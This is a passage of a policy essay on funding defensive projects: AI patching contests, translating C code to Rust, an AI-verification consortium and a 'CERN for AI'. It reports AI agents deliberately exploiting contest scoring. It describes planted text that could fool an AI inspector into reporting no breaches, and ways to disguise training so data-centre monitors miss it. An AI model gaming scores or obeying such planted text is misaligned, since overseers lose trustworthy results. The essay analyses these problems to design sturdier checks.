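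Many of the bad patches removed the symptom but not the fault. A common mistake was to stop an endless loop after a fixed number of steps instead of correcting the cause. Another patch prevented a crash in an image library but made the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. The agents weren't necessarily trying to cheat, but a contest that relied on the automatic checks would have awarded prize money for these patches.

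In some 2026 evaluations, AI agents deliberately exploited weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task. A larger prize gives entrants more reason to let their agents do this, so the rules have to make it unprofitable.

#### Hidden tests

Entrants can't tailor a patch to a test they haven't seen. AIxCC used unseen tests quite well, checking each patch against attacks from all the teams as well as the organisers' own. A patch that blocked only the attack its author knew about would probably fail.

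The organiser also has to limit retries. Suppose a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests by luck. With three attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 100 attempts, it is over 99%. AIxCC let teams replace earlier submissions with some penalty, which is reasonable for a handful of careful revisions but risky when an agent can make thousands.

A refundable deposit on each report would discourage mass submissions. If the deposit is $50 and the organiser returns it for every genuine flaw, a team that is right 90% of the time loses an average of $5 per report, while one that is right 2% of the time loses $49.

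#### Adversarial judging

The organiser could also pay other entrants to break a patch before its author collects the prize. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future contest in which systems attack competitors' patches. Entrants with a reason to be thorough would then do some of the judging, and the organiser would have to check only the successful attacks.

Something similar seems to have helped in AIxCC. Shellphish ran a fuzzer against each patch for five minutes before submitting it, and all its patches were accurate, compared with 84% of Team Atlanta's and 23% of Fuzzing Brain's. Zhang and colleagues caution that Shellphish also filtered its patches strictly and may have had easier ones to write.

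Having competitors attack patches won't catch every flaw. The patch that spoiled the colours created no new way to crash the program, so a competitor looking for crashes would have missed it. Someone who knows what the software is meant to do still has to review the patches.

#### Payment for deployed fixes

A funder could hold back part of the prize until maintainers accept a repair, and another part until most users have installed it. This ties payment most closely to security, but entrants control neither step. If maintainers accept one repair in eight, about the rate at which they have patched the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported, an $8,000 payment on acceptance is worth about $1,000 to an entrant, and less to one who can't afford to wait.

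The funder would also have to pay maintainers to review patches, since the scheme adds to their work. It should pay the same whether they accept or reject a patch, because maintainers paid only for acceptances would have a reason to accept bad patches.

### The Great Refactor

A funder could pay to replace the kind of code that produces flaws, instead of paying for flaws one at a time. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. It cites an estimate that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from mistakes in handling memory. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs. Heartbleed, a memory flaw in OpenSSL, affected at least half a million servers in 2014, when the project had five core developers.

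The work would go to a focused research organisation, a non-profit with a single technical goal and a limited life. It would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers and good tests, translate them, and help their users switch. The budget is about $98 million over five years, including $70 million for staff, $10 million in grants to maintainers and $5 million for AI services.

That is about $1 per line. In a talk, DARPA's Wallach (2026) quoted an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 per line. AI would therefore have to make rewriting about a thousand times cheaper.

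One recent project suggests that this is plausible. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its founder thought a rewrite would take a small team a year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The Stack's *11 days, 64 Claudes and $165,000* reports that with AI agents it took 11 days and $165,000, which is about 31 cents per line. A faster rewrite also leaves less time for the original program to gain features that the team then has to add to the new version.

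At 31 cents per line, translating 100 million lines would cost $31 million, six times what the Great Refactor sets aside for AI services. Prices may well fall enough by 2030 to close that gap. Bun's founder also knew the code and wanted the change, whereas the Great Refactor would often be translating other people's libraries.

Checking is a bigger concern. The budget pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. If they work 220 days a year for five years, each has to approve

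100,000,000 / (15 × 5 × 220) ≈ 6,100 lines a day

Nobody can read that much unfamiliar code carefully, so the plan depends on software to confirm automatically that the old and new versions behave the same way. Bradley and Sastry want to build such a tool, but acknowledge that even extensive tests may not be enough to establish this. Intel, which is working on the problem under a DARPA programme, also relies on AI for the core of its translations. Its *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that no universal, deterministic tool for translating C into safe Rust exists yet.

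Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. Their total also requires roughly one vulnerability per 1,000 lines of code. VulnCheck found a similar exploitation rate among flaws credited to Anthropic, with attackers having used two of 442. Even a tenth of the estimated savings would be twice the budget. But attackers who can no longer use memory flaws will switch to other methods, such as tricking employees, and the estimate doesn't seem to allow for this.

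The Great Refactor is still a proposal. *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, lists finding the $100 million among the project's remaining challenges.

### Operation Patchlight

The Great Refactor would leave users to install the new code themselves. Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* proposes a much larger programme that would also help with installation. He cites figures showing that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment, and that 53% of this equipment contains critical vulnerabilities.

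The programme has two parts. One would spend $1.4 billion over three years on non-profit organisations that find and fix flaws in open-source code. The money could pay for AI models and for people to choose projects, inspect patches and contact maintainers. The other would give $1 billion in quick grants to developers of AI tools for hospitals, power plants and similar users. Such a tool might detect that a patch conflicts with a hospital's existing software, then suggest how to change the software so that the patch can be installed.

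Brundage also wants AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year of free or cheap access for five years. In return, the government could offer them benefits such as faster permission to build data centres.

| | AI Cyber Challenge | Great Refactor | Operation Patchlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | Systems that find and patch flaws | Rust versions of 100 million lines of old code | Open-source repairs, and tools to help defenders install them |
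| Cost | $22.5 million in prizes, plus $1.4 million for integration | About $98 million over five years | $2.4 billion over three years, plus company credits |
| Who chooses the method | The entrants | One research organisation | Many grant recipients |
| Status | Finished in August 2025 | Proposal | Proposal |

Companies have since provided some of what Brundage wanted. Daybreak's $1 billion in subsidised access matches his target for one year, though not for five. Companies have not come as close to the $300 million he proposed spending on open-source security in 2026. The $12.5 million in joint grants through the Linux Foundation is about 4% of that amount.

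Brundage argues that the greatest risk is spending too little, but spending too fast is also a risk. His open-source budget would grow from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years, and the work needs experienced people, who take longer than that to train. If the money mostly bought more scanning, maintainers would be worse off. Some have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, according to SOFX's *Anthropic's Glasswing uncovers 10,000 critical software flaws, only 97 fixed upstream*.

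### Why maintenance doesn't suit a prize

Finding a flaw is a single task with a clear result. Anyone with the source code can try, and an input that crashes the program is good evidence of a flaw even if the judge has never heard of the sender. The finding is just as useful if the finder loses interest the next day.

Maintaining a repair has no such end point. Someone has to make sure the repair still works when other parts of the program change, and decide what to do when a user complains that it broke something. It is hard to test how well this is done. A prize for a year without serious flaws would reward maintainers for not looking for them, while a prize for each flaw fixed would reward them for leaving a few to fix later.

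The funder also gains less from an open contest, because it usually knows who can do the work. For an old library, that may be one or two people who have spent years on the code. Two teams can compete to find a flaw, but they can't both run the official version of the same library. If the loser keeps developing its own version, users have two versions to keep secure.

Maintainers also need a regular income. The Great Refactor's budget puts a Rust engineer at $280,000 a year with benefits and taxes. At that rate, AIxCC's $22.5 million in prizes would have paid 16 engineers for five years. Those engineers could have reviewed many patches, though they wouldn't have invented the seven new systems. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes a similar post, in which an engineer helps maintainers deal with the growing number of flaws that AI tools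 find.

A funder could still combine the two by using a contest to find the team that builds the best patching system, then give that team a contract to keep the system working and pay the maintainers who receive its patches. DARPA's $1.4 million for integration was a step toward this, but it equaled only 6% of the contest's prize money. A third of the prize money, or $7.5 million, would have paid for nearly 27 years of an engineer's time.

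## Who would build the tools for verifying AI agreements?

Tools for verifying AI agreements have almost no paying customers, unlike software security, which has some because banks, hospitals and cloud companies lose money when attackers get into their software. The main value of verification tools is that they could make possible an agreement between rivals, such as a limit on training certain models, but no such agreement exists. IFP thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

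One partial exception is that a bank renting an AI model may want proof that the model answering its questions is the one outside testers approved. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it co-hosted in May, describes this kind of proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. But a bank can usually trust the data centre's owner not to break into the hardware, while a government checking a rival's data centre has to assume that the owner will try. Companies will probably pay only for the easier version, which assumes the owner won't tamper with the hardware.

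### Four ways to check a data centre

Two countries might agree that certain data centres will run finished models (inference) but won't train new ones. Inspectors would probably combine several methods to check this.

#### Metering power and other signals

In each cycle of training, the model makes predictions, and the software calculates how each of the model's numbers should change and then updates them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Inference has no update step, so a meter clamped around the power cable can detect the difference without reading any data.

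Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 chip, running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using five seconds of signal, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways, testing each disguise against a detector trained only on the other three. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixes small updates to part of the model into a stream of ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheater would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to do the same work.

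Inspectors can't collect examples of every disguise in advance. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described an alternative in which inspectors record the operator's declared work and investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a small model on a single H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

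One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. But at the same rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips individually would get about 11,400 false alarms an hour. They would have to act only when many chips raised alarms at once, which makes sense for large training runs but would miss small ones.

The recording of declared work is also open to attack. Kimpson's software sets its alarm threshold so that about 5% of this recording would exceed it. Adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training. The monitor still flagged undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are running during the recording, which is what they want to use the meter to find out.

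Published tests haven't yet gone much beyond single chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training from a whole data centre's electricity use, but it uses simulated data because its authors had no real measurements.

#### Secure features in chips

A secure chip contains a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When a program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with the key. An inspector can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded the approved code, without seeing the data the code processes.

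Nvidia and other chip makers already sell versions of this under the name confidential computing. FAR.AI says current versions aren't enough because they offer limited protection against someone who can physically attack the chip, generally can't handle the largest models, and require everyone to trust the chip's designer with the keys. China and the United States would each have an obvious reason to doubt signatures from the other's chips.

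*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would wipe the cryptographic keys and could also destroy the chip. This would protect much better against physical attack, but somebody still has to build the case and pay a skilled team to try to break into it.

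#### Re-running a sample

The operator keeps a record of every computation and commits to it, for example by publishing a hash, so that nobody can change it later. Inspectors pick a few entries at random, rerun them on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. IFP likens this to a tax audit, which deters cheating even though nobody checks every receipt.

If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

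1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one entry in 100 is false, inspectors who check 300 entries have a 95% chance of catching the operator, whether the data centre ran ten thousand computations or ten billion. If one in 1,000 is false, they have to check 3,000 for the same chance.

Results can differ even when no one cheats, because chips round off their calculations and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If inspectors allow for small differences, they leave some room to cheat.

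*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that fixes the random choices a language model makes as it writes, so that an honest operator and an inspector should get nearly the same text. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect an operator who had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software meant to remove the remaining differences. The software reproduces every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, and so predicts their exact output.

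Matching results show only that the declared computations took place. An operator could still run others without recording them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore also proposes accounting for how the hardware is used over time, wiping its memory and disconnecting the servers from outside networks. This supporting work is further behind than the mathematics. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by the engineering firm Amodo, which rates the security of the re-running computers and the physical audits as "not on track". Attack testing of such systems had not started.

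Another option, from cryptography, is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Generating these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

#### A trusted AI inspector

An AI system gets access to the operator's code, logs and data. It looks for breaches and gives the other country only a minimal answer, such as "the agreement was not breached". Both sides then see its memory wiped. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so daily answers for ten years would come to fewer than 4,000 bits, far too few to hold a useful part of a large model.

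This approach could check terms that a power meter can't, such as a ban on using models for certain virology research. But the operator could plant text in its files that tricks the AI into reporting no violations, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defences against them. Both countries would also have to agree on which AI to trust. This is probably the least mature of the four approaches, because nobody can yet show that the AI it relies on would be reliable against a determined opponent.

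None of these methods works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. When this objection came up in the online discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a re-running system, the reply was that finding hidden sites is more a political problem than a technical one. IFP would have intelligence agencies look for them using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

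### A small field with expensive equipment

IFP estimates that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May workshop, but it also covered neighbouring subjects such as confidential computing, so both numbers could be right. If each of the 50 earns $300,000 a year, the field's salaries total $15 million a year.

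The equipment costs more. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. Researchers also need to open the machines, modify them and sometimes break them, which they can't do on a national research computer shared with hundreds of other users.

### The proposed consortium

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the IFP report that assessed the employees' letter on pacing, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose an AI Verification Consortium to coordinate work on verification tools. CAISI and industry would lead it jointly, with AI companies, chip designers, cloud companies and philanthropists taking part. The consortium would decide which claims need checking and by when, give grants to technical teams, and run shared testbeds with hardware donated by companies.

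IFP thinks philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but sees three advantages in involving the US government. It could persuade competing companies to cooperate, it knows which claims would matter in negotiations, and its participation would make the technology look more viable. But foreign governments may trust the tools less if the US government helped make them. IFP accepts this because it thinks speed matters more. That is reasonable for early prototypes, but becomes harder to defend as a design nears completion, since a tool that China refuses to install can't support an agreement with China. Publishing the designs from the start would help, and would take the consortium little time.

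#### Prizes for well-specified problems

Prizes like those that work for finding software flaws also suit some verification problems. IFP suggests prizes for identifying workloads from power and other signals, and for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Entrants would pay their own costs, so the consortium could launch the prizes quickly. ZPrize, an earlier industry-funded series, distributed more than $4 million for speeding up zero-knowledge cryptography and required entrants to share their code. Average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with gains of up to 150 times in one category.

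A prize for identifying undisguised training would add little now, given Gargiulo and Kulp's results. IFP likewise wants prizes in this area to focus on resistance to tampering.

#### A contest with mock agreements

The larger contest would give each team a small cluster of real AI hardware, using less than a megawatt of power, and a budget for building verification tools. The teams could be AI companies or national AI institutes. Judges would first review each team's plans on paper, which could reveal weaknesses that a technical attack might miss, such as an employee who could be blackmailed.

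The teams would then make mock agreements with each other, such as "only inference, no training", and install the tools they had agreed on. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without the others noticing, or by proving that another team had broken one.

The contest is designed this way because a verification tool has to work against someone who studies it and adapts. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, the detector did much worse on the hardest disguise when it hadn't seen that disguise before. When it had seen all four disguises but faced an unfamiliar model, its detection rate was 86–100%. The organiser therefore needs a steady supply of new disguises, and the best way to get them is to pay people when their disguises work. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts a disguise in response to the monitor, as contestants would do from the start.

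If teams were paid only for undetected breaches, they would stop trying once the tools became good enough. Suppose an undetected breach pays $1 million and each attempt costs a team $100,000 to prepare. If the tools catch half of all breaches, an attempt earns $500,000 on average, and teams will try. If the tools catch 95%, an attempt earns only $50,000 on average, and teams will stop. The organiser would then learn nothing more about the 5% of breaches that the tools miss, which would matter a great deal to a government relying on the tools. Raising the prize to more than $2 million would keep teams trying at 95%, but at 99% it would have to exceed $10 million. Paying a fee for each serious attempt would be easier to budget for.

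IFP would require proof of cheating, but evidence from a power meter is only probabilistic, so the organiser should also charge for wrong accusations. Without a charge, if one team in five is cheating and a correct accusation pays $500,000, accusing a team at random earns $100,000 on average. Charging more than $125,000 for each wrong accusation would make random accusations lose money on average.

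Automated research helps both sides of such a contest. An attacker could have AI agents try thousands of disguises against a copy of the detector. A treaty can't rely on secret tests, as a software contest can, because each government will insist on inspecting the instruments in its own data centres. The tools would therefore have to withstand agents that have full details of their design, and the contest should give attackers those details.

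Even then, IFP expects that no contest could match the effort a major power's intelligence service would make to defeat a real agreement. If a design passed, that would be a reason to continue with it, but governments would still need their own experts to attack it before relying on it.

### What had money by late 2026?

IFP also wants the consortium to build a pilot data centre in which every part is verifiable, to test whether the tools work together at a reasonable cost. It wants DARPA to fund complete prototypes and NSF the underlying science.

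| Proposal | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium led by CAISI and industry | No launch publicly known |
| Shared hardware testbeds | Small pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing |
| Prizes for well-specified problems | None publicly known |
| Contest with mock agreements | Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea |
| Fully verifiable data centre | No funded project publicly known |
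| DARPA prototype programme | None publicly known; AI Forge covers other problems |
| NSF research programme | None publicly known, though NSF has a suitable fund |

AI Forge, which DARPA helps to run, is the nearest existing US programme, but verification isn't one of its three areas. NSF could move faster than the others. It has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a scheme for technical problems that universities and companies can't easily solve, so, according to IFP, a verification project wouldn't need new money from Congress.

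CAISI is poorly placed to lead. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. One ideal prototyping cluster would cost more than its annual budget.

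Start-ups and philanthropists have done more so far. Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs computations on a rack of H200 chips, using Karvonen and colleagues' method, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The May workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving has run a programme to help people start organisations in the field.

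Lucid Computing's testbed comes closest to what IFP wants. It uses two servers with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute in Europe that also uses them for its ordinary work. Over 18 months, Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will attack the system by faking power readings, tampering with the hardware and hiding network traffic. Lucid can't see the attack plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

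This separation of builder and attacker is a good arrangement that any public programme could copy. But Lucid describes the project as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to go from 16 chips to 100,000, and Lucid expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and making sure each one is installed correctly.

### Could governments build them together?

American and Chinese companies both use large amounts of computing in third countries, so an agreement that ignored data centres there would be easy to evade. IFP wants the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of countries with national AI institutes, to develop common verification methods and work with similar institutes outside the group, including China's.

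Third countries could also test the tools. The United States and China would each have reason to doubt a test run by the other, but both might accept one run by, say, Singapore, with their own experts watching. Britain could pay for more of this work than the United States currently does, since its AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. Britain's research agency ARIA also commissioned the design for sealed chip cases. So far, though, the institutes have no publicly known joint programme to build verification tools.

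The United States and China have started talking about AI, but not about building verification tools. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue by November. *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026) describes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans to discuss how to test models before release and preserve human control, as well as a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

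Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Inspectors could hardly check this promise, since the software in a weapon can change in minutes. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

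IFP's request is modest enough for talks like these. IFP wants the two governments to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or have a third party do it. Even a short list of methods that China would never allow in its data centres would keep researchers from spending years on them.

### Project Vela

IFP's model for a DARPA programme is Project Vela, which the United States used to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. DARPA's predecessor, ARPA, began the project in 1959, when nobody knew whether there would be a treaty. It paid for satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and the atmosphere, and for research on telling underground explosions from earthquakes. The first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

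The negotiations also show how a gap in verification can limit an agreement. The two sides had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that by early 1963 their difference came down to the number of inspections allowed each year on Soviet territory. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept three. The final treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance.

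Vela is a good precedent for starting early, but AI verification is a harder problem. A satellite can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere without anyone's permission. It might show that a data centre is large and hot, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, so the instruments have to go inside the rival's building, where the rival can tamper with them. AI chips and training methods also change every year, while the flash of a nuclear explosion stays the same, so somebody would have to keep updating the instruments.

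Vela's instruments belonged to the United States, and only the United States had to trust them. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo also mentions, is a better precedent in this respect. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured nuclear explosions there with their own equipment. A comparable experiment for AI could begin with one unimportant data centre in each country.

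### Would anyone use the tools?

The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, a government could spend a lot of money on verification tools that go unused.

Whether that would be a waste depends on how much the tools raise the chance of an agreement. Suppose a programme costs $200 million and raises the chance from 4% to 5%. It is worth the money if an agreement would be worth at least $20 billion, which is small compared with the damage from a severe pandemic or a large cyberattack. But if the obstacle is purely political, the chance stays at 4% and the money is wasted.

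The test ban suggests that verification makes some difference, since the two sides wanted to ban more than they could agree to check. If governments suddenly want an AI agreement and have no tools to verify it, IFP expects them to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and a government may refuse either. They couldn't make up for lost years by spending more in the crisis, because building the hardware and getting rivals to trust it both take time.

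Some of the tools would also be useful without a treaty. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that data centres could use them to prove that nobody had sabotaged a customer's work, and that countries could export chips more freely if they could check how buyers used them. These uses are a good reason for companies to share the cost, but not for them to set all the requirements, because a customer who wants proof of good service doesn't need a tool that can withstand a foreign intelligence agency.

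### Could they become tools of surveillance?

Equipment that reports what a chip is doing could help a government watch its own citizens and companies. An Institute for Progress essay points out that chip features could also enforce limits, for example by preventing anyone from training a model above a certain size without a licence. A government could refuse these licences to its critics as well as to developers it considers unsafe.

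Companies would also have reason to worry that rivals might learn about their AI models from the meters on their power cables. Researchers have used power and magnetic signals to work out the structure of AI models and even to recover their parameters.

The usual reply is that the parties can agree in advance on a few facts for the tools to reveal and design them to reveal nothing else. This reply is more convincing for some designs than others. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million measurements a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A meter built to record no faster than that would give a spy much less data, though they didn't test how much it would still leak. Inspectors from both sides could open a sample of the meters and confirm the limit.

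A meter also can't turn a chip off. The sealed case that Petrie and colleagues propose could do so if someone loaded rules that required it, and whoever controls the rules could change them later. A public funder worried about surveillance could therefore put most of its money into meters and re-running. It could support chip features only if they report without enforcing, or if both countries must approve any rule change.

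## Would an international laboratory modelled on CERN do better?

Developing verification tools requires expensive hardware, and rival governments have to trust the result. An international laboratory could help with both problems because its members would share the cost of the equipment and could send their own experts to examine it. CERN has run particle physics experiments this way for over 70 years, and its model suits AI verification fairly well. But many proposals for a "CERN for AI" are for a laboratory that builds competitive AI models, which would cost far more and be much harder to share.

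### How CERN works

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect in 1954. CERN now has about 25 member states, which fund a budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Each state's share depends on its national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, though appointing the director-general takes two-thirds of the members. The council approves the budget and the large machines. Physicists from universities around the world propose and run the experiments, and most stay on their universities' payrolls.

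The convention also limits what the council can do. It bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Changing the convention requires every member's agreement, so a majority can't drop either rule.

CERN's members have a strong reason to stay together, because they share machines that none of them would build alone. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring. The council approved it in 1994, and it started up in 2008. Chatham House says this pooling of money and expertise allowed research on a scale that no single country could have reached, and that CERN inspired the design of organisations in molecular biology and astronomy.

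### How would countries split the bill?

Suppose three countries with national incomes of €4 trillion, €3 trillion and €1 trillion share a laboratory that costs €800 million a year. If they contribute in proportion to income, they pay €400 million, €300 million and €100 million. If the smallest country leaves, the other two must pay about €457 million and €343 million to maintain the budget, about 14% more each. A laboratory that hires people for five-year projects therefore needs its members to give long notice before leaving.

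A treaty can also reduce the temptation to wait for someone else to pay. Suppose an early-warning network for epidemics costs 10 and would be worth 2 to each of twenty states. If all twenty share the cost equally, each pays 0.5 and gains 1.5. But a state that stays out gains 2 if the others build the network anyway.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only when fifteen states have joined. If fourteen have joined, the fifteenth gets nothing by staying out, and by joining it gets

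2 − 10/15 ≈ 1.33

so it joins. CERN's convention likewise took effect only once enough of the founders had ratified it. The remaining five states can still use the network without paying, but at least it exists.

A laboratory can give those five a reason to join by reserving jobs, contracts or machine time for members. This does less harm than keeping the results from outsiders, since a software patch or a vaccine design that only members can use protects fewer people.

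### What do people mean by a "CERN for AI"?

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and sorts the competing ideas into five concepts. The need for sorting is clear from how differently people have used the comparison:

- Ursula von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, applied it to Europe's planned AI gigafactories, which researchers and companies would share.
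- The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*.
- Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggested merging the leading AI projects into one highly secure and transparent project.
- Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, wants an international body that studies the risks of AI.

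These would contribute very different amounts to defence. A shared data centre's contribution would depend on which projects ran on it, while nearly all the work of a body that studies AI risks would be defensive.

Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticises the Commission for using CERN's name for plans that fall far short of it. It calls for EU countries and like-minded partners to set up a real pan-European research centre themselves. The centre's main aim would be to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, so it might do little for vaccines or software security even if it were closer to CERN than the Commission's plans.

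RAND proposes comparing the five concepts using Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy. It covers an organisation's existing and potential competitors, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers.

The tool gives a discouraging picture of a laboratory that trains general AI models. The laboratory would compete with much richer companies, buy its chips from very few suppliers, and serve users who could easily switch to another model. A laboratory for verification tools would have hardly any competitors because the field is so small, but also hardly any customers until governments start negotiating an agreement.

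Porter's tool is for explaining which businesses can make a profit, and defensive public goods rarely make one. A laboratory for them could look like a bad business and still be worth far more than it costs. A government using the tool would also need to count the benefits to everyone who doesn't pay.

### Three proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has one of the most detailed plans. Its report *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that resembles DARPA at least as much as CERN. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers, while in-house teams would do the work that needed more security. The institution would be a joint undertaking under EU law, like EuroHPC JU. An earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. That is about €11 billion a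 year, roughly eight times CERN's budget, and a country that paid a fifth of it would owe over €2 billion a year.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several Oxford researchers, propose that "AI bridge powers" pool their chips, researchers and data to train their own models. Bridge powers are mid-sized economies that have considerable AI talent and computing but can't on their own keep up with the United States or China. The group argues that each country must otherwise choose between depending on foreign models, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, and falling behind by using them less.

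Frazier starts with regulation. Researchers would identify risks and make recommendations, governments would turn those recommendations into rules, and the remaining questions would guide the next round of research. He considers whether local, national or international bodies should do the research, and concludes that an international one would be best.

A laboratory of this last kind could be fairly small. Suppose it had 300 staff at €300,000 each and 5,000 chips at €2 an hour. Its annual cost would be

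300 × €300,000 + 5,000 × 8,760 × €2 ≈ €178 million

or about a sixtieth of the Centre for Future Generations' budget. The table uses these hypothetical figures for the safety laboratory.

| | Centre for Future Generations | Abecassis and colleagues | Safety-only laboratory, with Frazier's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and a stronger European economy | Frontier models that members control | Research on AI risks, to inform regulation |
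| Members | EU and EEA countries at first, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Bridge powers, in Europe and elsewhere | Countries acting through an international body |
| Computing | Enough to compete with leading companies | Members' existing and planned data centres, pooled | 5,000 chips (hypothetical) |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure, and several billion per model by 2028 | About €178 million a year (hypothetical) |
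| Governance | A board of member states, advised by two independent expert boards | Collective control by member states | Lessons from CERN and the UN's climate science panel |
| Results | Open work with universities, tighter security for sensitive work, and some licensing for revenue | Guaranteed access for members | Recommendations that governments can turn into rules |

#### Would they have to work on defence?

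The Centre for Future Generations lists four research areas: making AI systems understandable and reliable, scaling up promising approaches, applications for social problems, and hardware for responsible AI. The first would help people keep AI systems under control, and the fourth could include secure chips for verification. But scaling up AI systems can use almost any amount of computing. A director under pressure to show that Europe is competitive could devote 90% of the chips to it and still have projects in all four areas.

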